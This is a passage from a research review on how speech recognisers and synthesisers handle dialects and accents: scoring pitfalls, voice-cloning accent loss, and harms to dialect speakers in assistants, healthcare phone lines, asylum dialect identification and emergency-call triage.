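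Using a second recogniser can also change which system scores better. Habibi scored better than ElevenLabs on Saudi and Iraqi with the general recogniser, but worse on both with the dialect recognisers. Listeners preferred ElevenLabs' pronunciation on Saudi, matching the dialect recogniser, and Habibi's on Iraqi, matching the general one.

### When a more dialectal voice scores worse

One Habibi experiment suggests that closed-loop scoring can penalise a voice for becoming more dialectal. The researchers tested one model with and without a label naming the dialect. With the Moroccan label, the general recogniser's WER rose from 36.1% to 40.1%, while the Moroccan recogniser's fell from 43.8% to 42.6%. With the Algerian label, the general recogniser's WER rose from 28.9% to 31.7%, while the Algerian recogniser's hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that the labels made the speech more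 dialectal, and so harder for a recogniser biased towards MSA to transcribe. The researchers did not ask listeners to compare the two versions, so this is an inference.

*NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) describes a summer 2026 contest to synthesise sentences in ten Arabic dialects. The organisers scored the results with two WER-type measures and three automatic estimates of sound quality. Only one team entered, with a system that used a voice sample suited to each dialect, or to a neighbouring dialect where it had none. The organisers' baseline read all ten dialects in a single voice with no instruction about dialect, yet had a better average than the entry on all five measures. On Moroccan sentences, the entry had a WER of 55.5% and the baseline 27.3%.

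In informal listening, the organisers found that the baseline spoke every dialect in much the same MSA-like manner, which none of the five measures penalised. They had also set the recogniser used for scoring, the same Omnilingual model, to MSA. The entry may have been less clear as well as more dialectal, and the organisers acknowledge that these two effects can't be separated without listener ratings.

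The problem affected the comparison of the three Swiss German routes as well as the Arabic results. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) warns that fluent speech in one variety of Pashto could get an unfairly high WER from a recogniser that favours another.

### Egyptian speech from synthetic podcasts

Closed-loop scores are even harder to trust when the recogniser used for scoring also helped to make the training data. *LLM-to-Speech* (Khamis and Ali, 2026) presents NileTTS, a set of 38 hours of synthetic Egyptian Arabic speech. Language models wrote reports in Egyptian Arabic on medicine, sales and everyday topics. Google's NotebookLM turned each report into a podcast conversation between a male and a female synthetic host, and Whisper transcribed the audio. People checked all of the sales material, which is just over half the total, and a sample of the rest.

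They then fine-tuned XTTS-v2, the multilingual voice-cloning model that the Swiss podcast team also used. On held-out conversations, with Whisper transcribing the synthesised speech, the WER fell from 26.8% to 18.8% and the character error rate from 8.1% to 4.1%.

Some of this gain may be circular, because Whisper transcribed both the training audio and the synthesised test speech. Suppose Whisper always writes a certain Egyptian word in its MSA form. The synthesiser then learns to pronounce that spelling as the Egyptian word. When Whisper transcribes the synthesised speech, it writes the MSA spelling again, which matches the reference, and the scorer counts no error. An Egyptian who typed the word as it sounds might get a different result. Khamis and Ali acknowledge that using Whisper twice may inflate their scores. They listened to 50 clips themselves and found them natural and accurate,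 but they did not collect formal listener ratings.

The Egyptian training speech also came from another synthesiser, so the voices probably inherited its mistakes. Still, a small team could now give an open model a usable Egyptian voice this way because a commercial system already spoke the dialect well. The method is less useful for a dialect that no existing system speaks.

### Chinese dialects and the sample voice

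In Chinese, the quality of a synthetic dialect depends partly on whose voice the system is copying. *PilotTTS* tested its system on 14 dialects in three situations. Listeners failed a clip if more than 10% of its pronunciation did not belong to the requested dialect.

| Voice sample | Clips in the right dialect (%) | Clips that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks the requested dialect | 91.8 | 8.2 |
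| Speaks Mandarin | 86.5 | 13.5 |
| Speaks a different dialect | 85.4 | 14.6 |

Failures were about two thirds more common when the sample was in Mandarin, even though the developers had trained the system on Mandarin samples to prevent this. *Task Vector in TTS* (2025) treats synthesis from a dialect sample as the easy task and synthesis from a Mandarin sample as the hard one, because every model it tested came close to real speech when the sample was already in the dialect. Habibi also depends on its sample, and without one its WER on Emirati, measured with the Emirati recogniser, rose from 4.9% to 10.7%.

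A company that wants a synthetic version of its Mandarin-speaking announcer to address customers in Sichuanese faces a harder task than a Sichuanese speaker who wants a copy of their own voice.

The PilotTTS results don't show which dialects are worst, because the developers published only averages over all 14. They also left out competing systems because, they said, listeners' subjective opinions dominated the results. Feng et al. compared five dialects using an earlier system, CosyVoice 2, with colleagues who were native speakers as judges. Cantonese got the highest ratings and the dialect of Tianjin, a city near Beijing, got the lowest. The test had only ten sentences.

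A system can also pronounce each word acceptably without sounding like a local. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), native speakers judged 50 synthesised sentences in each of 20 Chinese dialects. They rated 93.5% of the clips perfect for pronunciation, but only 66.7% perfect for dialect authenticity, meaning that the speech did not drift towards Mandarin or another dialect. Most of the remaining clips had mild faults, and about 2% had serious ones.

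### Five accents of English

A similar difference between speech quality and accent accuracy appeared in English. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, on African, American, Australian, British and Indian accents. The voices read standard English, so the study covers accents but not dialect words or grammar.

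In the first survey, 250 people listened to ready-made voices that the services had labelled with the listener's own accent. They did not know this and had to choose which of the five accents they were hearing. They also rated each voice for naturalness and intelligibility on a five-point scale. The last column gives the rating relative to American voices, adjusted for the service and the voice's pitch.

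| Accent label | Listeners who agreed with the label, Speechify (%) | Listeners who agreed, ElevenLabs (%) | Quality rating compared with American voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 98 | 100 | – |
| British | 90 | 82 | +0.16 |
| Australian | 81 | 0 | +0.13 |
| African | 78 | 10 | +0.14 |
| Indian | 67 | 12 | +0.07 |

None of the differences in quality between the five accents was statistically significant. But this does not show that the services spoke all five equally well, because listeners were often rating a voice that did not have the accent on its label. Most people who heard ElevenLabs' African, Australian and Indian voices thought they were American or British. ElevenLabs' ratings were 0.29 points higher than Speechify's.

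In the second survey, another 250 people compared recordings with clones of the same speakers. On average, they rated how well the clone reproduced the accent at 69% for Speechify and 78.5% for ElevenLabs, with little difference between accents. The question was loosely worded. It asked how well the first voice imitated the speech style of the second, but the order was random, so the first voice was sometimes the real person. The recordings also came from an archive mostly of immigrants' speech, and their accents may no longer match their country of birth.

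### Hearing one's own clone

In the third part of the study, Michel and colleagues cloned the voices of 26 people from one-minute recordings and interviewed them between August and October 2024. Fifteen complained that Speechify had flattened their accent, removed it or given them a different one. They included all five British interviewees, four of the six Africans and two of the three Australians, but only two of the six Americans and two of the six Indians. One interviewee's first response to the clone was "who is that?"

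Interviewees thought ElevenLabs did better for every accent. Eight could not tell the clone from their recording, and one suspected it was a copy of the file. Six felt it exaggerated their accent. Unlike the survey listeners, interviewees knew which service had made each clone, and they were judging clones of their own voices.

People did not always welcome an accurate clone. Just over half of the responses favoured a robotic voice, so that people could tell it was artificial. A few interviewees liked the Speechify clone because it was clearer and less accented than their own speech, and would consider using it for a presentation.

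The phrase in the study's title comes from an interviewee describing a voice assistant's Indian accent, not a cloned voice. The interviewee found the accent so stereotyped that it could feel like mockery, and chose the default voice instead. Another interviewee, from the African group, concluded that such systems were perhaps "not meant for us". The researchers found many interviewees through personal contacts, so the group was probably more international than most speakers of these accents.

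### Newer clones

Both companies have updated their services since 2024, and ElevenLabs has moved from Eleven Multilingual v2, the model in that study, to v3, which Habibi's developers tested. The study's specific figures, such as no listeners recognising the Australian voices, therefore describe older versions of the services. But tests from 2026 still show that cloning can weaken an accent.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, using three commercial services: ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice. The 67 listeners found that accented clones resembled their original speakers less than standard clones did, although the difference was not significant for ElevenLabs. They also found the clones easier to understand than the originals,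 especially for accented speakers. The services seem to have moved the accented voices towards standard Mandarin.

Two details weaken that conclusion. The accented recordings came from a conversational corpus and the standard ones from a corpus made for speech synthesis, so some of the gain in clarity may come from cleaner sound. The researchers also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' own dialect region, who might not have found the originals hard to understand.

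In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) used listeners from the speaker's own region. They cloned two Scottish and two Australian voices with two open systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT, and asked 47 Scots and Australians to compare each cloned clip with a recording of the same sentence. As a benchmark, they included SPARC, which rebuilds the actual recording and so should keep its accent.

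| Voice | F5-TTS, similarity of accent (1 to 5) | MaskGCT | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian woman | 3.14 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Australian man | 2.81 | 3.16 | 3.10 |
| Scottish woman | 1.98 | 2.54 | 3.91 |
| Scottish man | 2.06 | 2.48 | 3.57 |

The Scottish clones scored 1.1 to 1.9 points below the benchmark, so the systems lost much of the accent. The Australian clones scored about as well as the benchmark, but the benchmark scored poorly on the Australian accent. SPARC had badly distorted the Australian woman's voice, and listeners tend to mark down the accent when the voice sounds wrong. Four voices are also too few to rank the two accents.

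The usual automatic check, which measures how similar two voices are, could not have revealed the Scottish problem. The researchers tried two voice-similarity scores. One had almost no relationship with the listeners' accent ratings, and the other tended to be higher for clips that listeners rated lower (a correlation of −0.32).

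## What do these failures do to the people who speak these varieties?

Researchers have studied how often speech systems fail on dialects much more thoroughly than how those failures affect dialect speakers. The evidence on these effects varies widely in quality, so each effect below has a label. "Measured" means researchers compared a system's results on dialect and on the standard variety. "Reported" means speakers described the effect themselves. "Plausible but undocumented" means known error rates make the effect likely, but no tests or cases have been published.

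The measured losses come from laboratory tests of simple tasks, and the reported losses come from English speakers in the United States and Britain. Most of the worst harms, such as a delayed ambulance or a wrongly refused asylum claim, are plausible but undocumented.

### Measured: more misunderstood commands in Bavarian

A voice assistant has to work out what a user wants, such as an alarm or a weather forecast, a task called intent classification. Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, measured how much accuracy systems lose on this task when the command is in Bavarian instead of Standard German.

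The test used 412 commands, each in Standard German and Bavarian. "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday", for example, is *Erinnere mich Stephanie am Dienstag anzurufen* in Standard German and *Erinner mi d Stephanie am Dienstag ozumruafa* in Bavarian. One native speaker of both recorded all the commands, so the voice and the recording conditions were the same. The systems had to assign each command to one of ten intents. They had learned the task from about 2,500 Standard German commands and no Bavarian ones.

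The researchers compared three kinds of system. The first reads the written command, the second uses a recogniser to transcribe the spoken command and then reads the transcript, and the third classifies the recording without transcribing it. The table shows the share of commands each kind interpreted correctly, averaged over several models.

| What the system works from | Standard German (%) | Bavarian (%) | Loss on dialect (points) |
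|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 81.8 | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| A recogniser's transcript | 77.1 | 52.5 | 24.6 |
| Speech | 70.6 | 60.8 | 9.8 |

The systems that worked directly from speech were the worst on Standard German and the best on Bavarian. Their German average was low partly because some of the models were weak. The strongest one, which used the encoder of Whisper large-v3, did well on both and correctly interpreted 82.7% of the German commands and 72.5% of the Bavarian ones. When the same version of Whisper wrote a transcript for a text model, the figures were 80.8% and 61.4%. A developer who tested only in Standard German would see a difference of 2 points between the two designs and might choose the one with the transcript. That choice would lower accuracy for Bavarian speakers by 11 points.

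The word error rate (WER) made the damage look worse than it was. Scored against Standard German text, Whisper large-v3's WER was 8% on the German commands and 67% on the Bavarian ones, but the share of misunderstood commands only doubled, from 19% to 39%. Translators had produced the German and Bavarian commands separately from English and sometimes chose different wordings, which accounts for some of the 67%. The researchers also checked the transcripts of 125 sentences by hand and found that otherwise poor transcripts often kept the words that revealed the user's intent.

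A second experiment, on Swiss German, shows that the style of the transcript matters. Text models trained in Standard German to sort sentences into ten topics were tested on the SwissDial corpus. They got 54% right on Standard German text and 44% on written Swiss German. On Whisper large-v3's transcripts of the spoken dialect, they got 53%. On transcripts from two XLS-R models, whose spelling is closer to the sound of the dialect, they got only 32% to 33%. A recogniser that turns dialect into standard text can therefore make up for a text model's weakness in dialect, but one that produces garbled, half-dialectal text lowers its accuracy further.

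These losses were measured under laboratory conditions. The Bavarian results depend on one person reading prepared sentences, and the researchers deliberately left out the large language models that now run many assistants. A model trained on more Bavarian might show a smaller loss. In the text-only test, mBERT, the only model with Bavarian in its training data, scored 65% on the Bavarian commands, compared with 54% to 59% for the others. The experiment also counts only the first attempt. In everyday use, a person whose command fails can try again, so the burden becomes the extra effort.

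### Reported: repeating, speaking differently, giving up

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked speakers of several varieties of American English about that effort. Between July 2023 and August 2025 they recruited 494 people, of whom 215 fitted the target groups and gave nearly complete answers. Participants answered the same questions either in a recorded interview or online. They were mostly African Americans in Atlanta, Black and French Creole people on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana, Caribbean and Hispanic people in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson, some of whom also spoke languages such as Navajo or Yaqui.

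The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each answer. They could choose more than one. A dash means the Atlanta questionnaire, an earlier version, did not offer the option. In those rows, the last column covers only the other 129 participants.

| Answer | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 87 | 75 | 84 | 84 | 83 |
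| Speak louder | – | 59 | 84 | 88 | 73 |
| Slow down | – | 69 | 72 | 76 | 71 |
| Do the task by hand | – | 59 | 77 | 80 | 69 |
| Stop using the technology | 48 | 36 | 56 | 80 | 50 |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 16 | 26 | 47 | 28 | 27 |
| Ask someone else to speak | 10 | 21 | 37 | 36 | 22 |
| Feel that the technology ignores their culture, ethnicity or race | 44 | 52 | 63 | 72 | 53 |
| Feel self-conscious about their speech | 17 | 36 | 26 | 44 | 27 |

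In Atlanta, 58% said they changed the way they spoke or switched to another variety of English. At the other three sites, 60% changed their words and 67% pronounced them more carefully. One Gulf Coast participant put on what they called a "white voice" when they wanted Siri to respond at once. Another spoke slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, which worked but felt like a compromise.

Many participants blamed themselves, even when they knew they were not at fault. One Tucson participant said their first thought was always that they were doing something wrong, but acknowledged in the same answer that it was not the speaker's fault. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," said a participant in Atlanta. One interviewee in the study of cloned voices concluded that such technology was perhaps not meant for them.

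One Gulf Coast participant could not get Siri to recognise friends' names with Black cultural roots, so it rang the wrong person. It also failed to find songs with slang in their titles.

These answers are good evidence of what the participants do and feel, but not of how much more trouble they have than other speakers. The study had no comparison group of people with a mainstream accent, who also repeat themselves to voice assistants, and it did not measure how often recognisers misheard the participants. The researchers recruited partly through a conference of Black engineers in Atlanta and a university in Miami, so differences between the sites may reflect who took part as much as how they speak. Tucson, which has the highest figures on most questions, had only 25 participants.

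Liang and Wassink describe the 50% who stop using the technology as having discontinued it completely. But the question was about what people do when a system fails to understand them, and all participants said they used voice technology regularly. Some of the 50% probably meant that they give up on that occasion or on that device.

More than 80% of participants still expected the technology to understand them at least three quarters of the time, and 76% said they would provide recordings of their voices to improve it. One participant, who had felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" by the failures, was willing to help but wanted to be paid. Developers who offer fair terms may therefore find contributors of dialect speech more easily than the scarcity of transcribed recordings suggests.

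### Reported: an automated receptionist in Yorkshire

People can switch off a voice assistant at home, but they may be unable to avoid one when they call a public service. In August 2026, patients in Rotherham, in northern England, complained that an automated telephone receptionist called EMMA could not understand their Yorkshire accents. Doctors' surgeries had introduced it to shorten phone waiting times, according to Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026). Healthwatch Rotherham, the local patients' watchdog, passed on the complaints and warned that the system could exclude people.

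Tech Times UK reported that patients had to go to the surgery in person, but Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, reported that some did not see a doctor at all. It matters which was more common, because a missed appointment can delay a diagnosis and is more serious than an extra journey.

The complaints are evidence that patients had trouble with EMMA, but a poor line or a confusing menu can also make a call fail. To separate these causes from the effect of accent, the operator could compare how often calls from people with and without a Yorkshire accent ended in a booking.

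### A known error rate with unknown consequences: asylum seekers in Germany

A system can also harm dialect speakers by drawing the wrong conclusion from how they speak. Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software called DIAS to help establish where asylum seekers come from. DIAS estimates which dialect a person speaks rather than transcribing their words, so a mistake can lead officials to doubt the person's account of their origin.

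*Where Are You Really From?* (2026), an article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, describes the procedure. People over 14 whose identity papers are missing or suspect describe a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. The software compares the recording with its models of Dari, Persian and five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Levantine, Egyptian, Iraqi and Gulf). It returns percentages, such as 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. If the result contradicts the applicant, officials can ask more pointed questions at the hearing.

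The office puts the recognition rate at up to 85%. Vallorani (2026), in *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence*, reports the same figure as an acknowledged 15% margin of error. What this means for applicants depends on how many of them are telling the truth. Suppose that the software labels 85% of speakers correctly, that every wrong label contradicts a truthful applicant and that every correct one exposes an untruthful applicant. If 90 of every 100 people tested are truthful, the software contradicts

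0.15 × 90 ≈ 14 truthful people and 0.85 × 10 ≈ 9 untruthful people

so about three in five contradictions are mistaken. If only half of those tested are truthful, about one in seven is. The true share is unknown, and some wrong labels will not conflict with the applicant's story.

The error rate is probably higher for some groups. Verfassungsblog points to people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects, and people whose speech has changed during years of migration. The Arabic of eastern Syria, for example, resembles that of Iraq, so a Syrian who tells the truth about their origin could be labelled Iraqi. The categories are also very broad. One of the five possible answers for Arabic is "Maghrebi", a label too vague for Sullivan and colleagues' benchmark.

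Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Vallorani writes that Germany has not disclosed where most of the speech in the databases comes from, apart from a Levantine collection bought from the University of Pennsylvania. According to Verfassungsblog, the Linguistic Data Consortium at that university supplied speech data, and the company Clickworker supplied a small part. The last proper check of the training data was in 2023. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but its results were still unpublished in June 2026.

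Linguists have doubted the software for some time. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who thought that telling Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto apart was "probably pretty much hopeless". The office stopped using DIAS for Pashto in April 2023. Seven other countries, including Austria, Sweden and Switzerland, agreed to join a pilot project, according to AlgorithmWatch, but in June 2026 Germany was still the only country using such software in practice.

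The office stresses that DIAS only assists officials, who weigh several kinds of evidence, but it could not explain how much weight the DIAS result carries in a decision. No court cases about DIAS were pending in June 2026. The software may rarely decide a case, or applicants may be unable to tell when it has, since they get little information about how it works. Wrongly refused claims are therefore a plausible but undocumented harm. The size of that harm also depends on the alternative, because without DIAS officials would rely more on questions about local geography and customs, which also produce errors.

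### Designed but not tested: emergency calls in the Caribbean

Emergency callers have little time to repeat themselves. TRIDENT, a 2025 proposal by Galbraith and colleagues for helping dispatchers with Caribbean callers, is based on the idea that stress makes recognition errors more likely. Speaking Standard English takes many Jamaicans some mental effort, so a frightened caller may slip into Patois, which recognisers handle worst. The researchers base this on studies of bilingual speakers and of Jamaican speech. The harm is plausible but undocumented, because there are no collections of Caribbean emergency calls.

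Their design treats the recogniser's uncertainty as a warning sign. It ranks waiting callers during a disaster, when calls outnumber dispatchers, and leaves all medical decisions to people. A caller describes the emergency to a machine for 15 to 30 seconds, and the system then calculates three scores.

The first is the recogniser's confidence in its transcript of N pieces of text:

confidence = exp((1/N) × Σ log P(pieceᵢ | audio, earlier pieces))

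This is a kind of average of the probabilities that Whisper assigned to the pieces it wrote. A value below 0.7 counts as low.

For the second score, a language model reads the transcript and rates its urgency from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold. In the researchers' example, "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" ("the children are trapped in the fire") gets 80, made up of 25 points for a fire, 30 for an immediate threat to life, 15 for vulnerable people and 10 for at least two people affected.

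The third score measures distress in the voice from its pitch (P), the variation in its pitch (V), its loudness (E) and tiny irregularities in the vibration of the vocal cords (J), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

distress = 0.30 × P + 0.35 × V + 0.20 × E + 0.15 × J

A value above 0.5 counts as high. The combination of the three scores decides the caller's place in the queue.

| Confidence in the transcript | Urgency of the words | Distress in the voice | Place in the queue |
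|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Immediate |
| High | High | Low | Elevated |
| High | Low | High | Monitor |
| High | Low | Low | Routine |
| Low | High | High | Immediate |
| Low | High | Low | Elevated |
| Low | Low | High | Immediate |
| Low | Low | Low | Routine, with a check of the sound quality |

This design would help a panicking caller whose Patois the recogniser cannot transcribe, because calls with low confidence and high distress go straight to a dispatcher. It would help a calm caller much less. If a composed neighbour reports a trapped child in Patois and the transcript is garbled, the system may detect no urgent words and no distress, and put the call in the routine queue. The same report in Standard English would get elevated priority, so the design would then keep part of the disadvantage it is meant to remove.

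Whisper's confidence scores may also fail to flag errors, because they may stay high when it replaces a dialect word with a similar-sounding standard one. A fluent but wrong transcript of a calm call would also go into the routine queue.

Galbraith and colleagues did not test the complete system, try it on real Caribbean emergency calls or compare its queue with the judgement of experienced dispatchers. They fine-tuned Whisper Medium on about 28,000 clips of Caribbean broadcasts, which sound very different from emergency calls, and took the thresholds from earlier research without optimising them. The distress score is especially uncertain, since a study they cite found that software recognised emotions with 63% accuracy on a standard test collection but only 46% on real emergency calls. The researchers acknowledge these gaps and list such tests as future work.

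### Plausible but undocumented: medical notes, courts and call centres

More and more doctors use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. A mishearing could put a wrong symptom or dose into a patient's record. When Whisper transcribed mock clinical interviews in Swiss German, its errors included a wrong time and invented sentences. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating scribes, reports that most published evaluations cover English-speaking patients in simple consultations. It also reports that doctors' own notes describe patients from minority backgrounds in stigmatising terms more often than other patients. A scribe's notes should therefore be compared with doctors' notes for the same group of patients.

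Documented cases from courts and call centres are harder to find. In court, a transcript can become the official record of a witness's words, so one wrong word could matter more than dozens in a voice message. The harm in call centres is probably smaller but more frequent, and similar to what the patients in Rotherham described.

### What speakers of German dialects want

In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) asked 327 speakers of German dialects and Low German, a regional language of northern Germany, which technologies they would find useful for their variety. The online questionnaire ran for three weeks in September and October 2023. Most respondents (72%) spoke a dialect from Germany, 14% from Switzerland and 6% from Austria.

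| Technology | Would find it useful (%) |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71 |
| Recogniser that turns dialect speech into Standard German text | 61 |
| Recogniser that turns dialect speech into dialect text | 58 |
| Chatbot that understands written dialect | 52 |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48 |
| Synthesiser that reads dialect text aloud | 47 |
| Chatbot that answers in written dialect | 34 |
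| Spelling or grammar checker for dialect | 25 |

Respondents preferred systems that understand dialect over systems that produce it, and speech over text. Several worried that a system would not reproduce their own dialect accurately enough. Although 66% write in dialect at least occasionally, mostly in text messages, 65% opposed a standard spelling for their dialect. Some disliked spelling checkers because these might replace their town's forms with arbitrary ones.

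The two answers about recognisers, 61% and 58%, differ by only about ten people, and respondents could favour both. The survey therefore doesn't support building only systems that write Standard German. Bär and colleagues cite the 61% as evidence of demand for such systems but leave out the 58%.

What respondents wanted also varied by region. Of the 46 Swiss respondents, 87% wanted assistants that understand dialect. Swiss respondents were also more interested than German and Austrian ones in transcripts, whether in Standard German or in dialect. Speakers of Low German, which has several spelling systems, were more open to a standard spelling and to spelling checkers.

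Enthusiasts probably had a strong influence on these figures. The researchers spread the questionnaire partly through dialect societies, and 35% of respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Excluding these respondents hardly changed the ranking of the technologies, but the general population may be less interested in all the technologies. The researchers also asked whether a technology would be useful, but not whether respondents would use it themselves, so the ratings may include its usefulness to other people.

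### What Arabic speakers want

No comparable survey of Arabic speakers seems to exist. In the position paper *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, Keleg (2025) identifies which varieties Arabic speakers want to use with technology as an open research question and suggests learning from the German survey. A study would also have to ask about English and French, because many Arabic speakers are bilingual and the same person may prefer different languages for different tasks. Without such a study, developers rely on guesses. For example, one team translating exam questions into Moroccan Arabic removed those it considered too technical for people who would use a system in that dialect.

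The closest evidence is a survey in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that Amazon commissioned for its assistant Alexa. According to Fast Company Middle East, 65% of participants preferred Arabic as their main language for voice assistants, and Gulf Arabic was the most popular dialect. tbreak's *85% in the UAE and KSA are talking to voice assistants* reports that 56% thought it was important for assistants to understand regional accents and expressions.

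Amazon sells the product, and two wealthy Gulf states cannot represent Morocco, Egypt or Sudan. The figures also concern which language people want to speak with an assistant. They don't show whether Arabic speakers would want a recogniser to write down their dialect or turn it into Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which is where current systems differ most.

### Does standard text serve dialect speakers or sideline them?

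Bär and colleagues think it natural for Swiss German recognisers to write Standard German, since the dialect has no standard spelling and all its speakers understand Standard German. Such systems would also help people who do not speak the dialect, including immigrants, to follow local television, voice messages and conversations between colleagues. The SwissDial experiment adds a technical reason, because software given Whisper's standard-like transcripts handled Swiss German almost as well as Standard German.

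One objection to transcribing dialect in Standard German or Modern Standard Arabic is that the text discards the speaker's own words and grammar, and a reader cannot tell which changes the system made. Many of the Americans in the study by Liang and Wassink resented having to suppress their way of speaking to be understood. A system that accepts dialect but always writes the standard removes that burden, but it still treats the dialect as something to correct, at least in writing.

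Language models may strengthen this tendency. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) examines which versions of Arabic sentences text models prefer. All but one preferred MSA to Egyptian Arabic, and the exception, NileChat-4B, had received extra training on Egyptian text. All the models preferred a prestigious variety of Egyptian to a less prestigious one, even when the rest of the sentence was in the less prestigious variety. They did prefer the less prestigious variety to ungrammatical text.

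If the language models that write or correct recognisers' transcripts have the same preferences, a speaker from a less prestigious region could ask for dialect output and get a transcript in the dialect of the capital. Some of the German respondents had a similar worry about spelling checkers. The experiment covered only text models, so the effect on speech recognition is plausible but undocumented.

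The disagreement is easier to settle for particular uses than in general. Standard German is the obvious choice for the minutes of a Swiss meeting. In a court record, an oral history or a linguist's interview, the exact words matter, so a standard version can accompany a dialect transcript or the recording but should not replace it. The main problem is that users of systems such as Whisper cannot choose, and the training data determine which form they get.

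It is also unclear how output in the standard language affects the dialects themselves. Bär and colleagues suggest that translating dialect speech can help preserve dialects. That could happen if people keep speaking dialect where they would otherwise switch to the standard. In the German survey, 31% of respondents expected to use their dialect more if suitable technology existed, and 54% thought such technology would make dialect more attractive to young people. But every automatic transcript in the standard adds to the standard text available for training future models and adds no dialect text. Both effects are plausible, and neither has been measured.

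Most respondents wanted voice assistants that understand dialect, and these may avoid the dispute because they do not have to show the user any text. In the Bavarian experiment, the systems that never produced a transcript were also the ones whose performance dropped the least on dialect.
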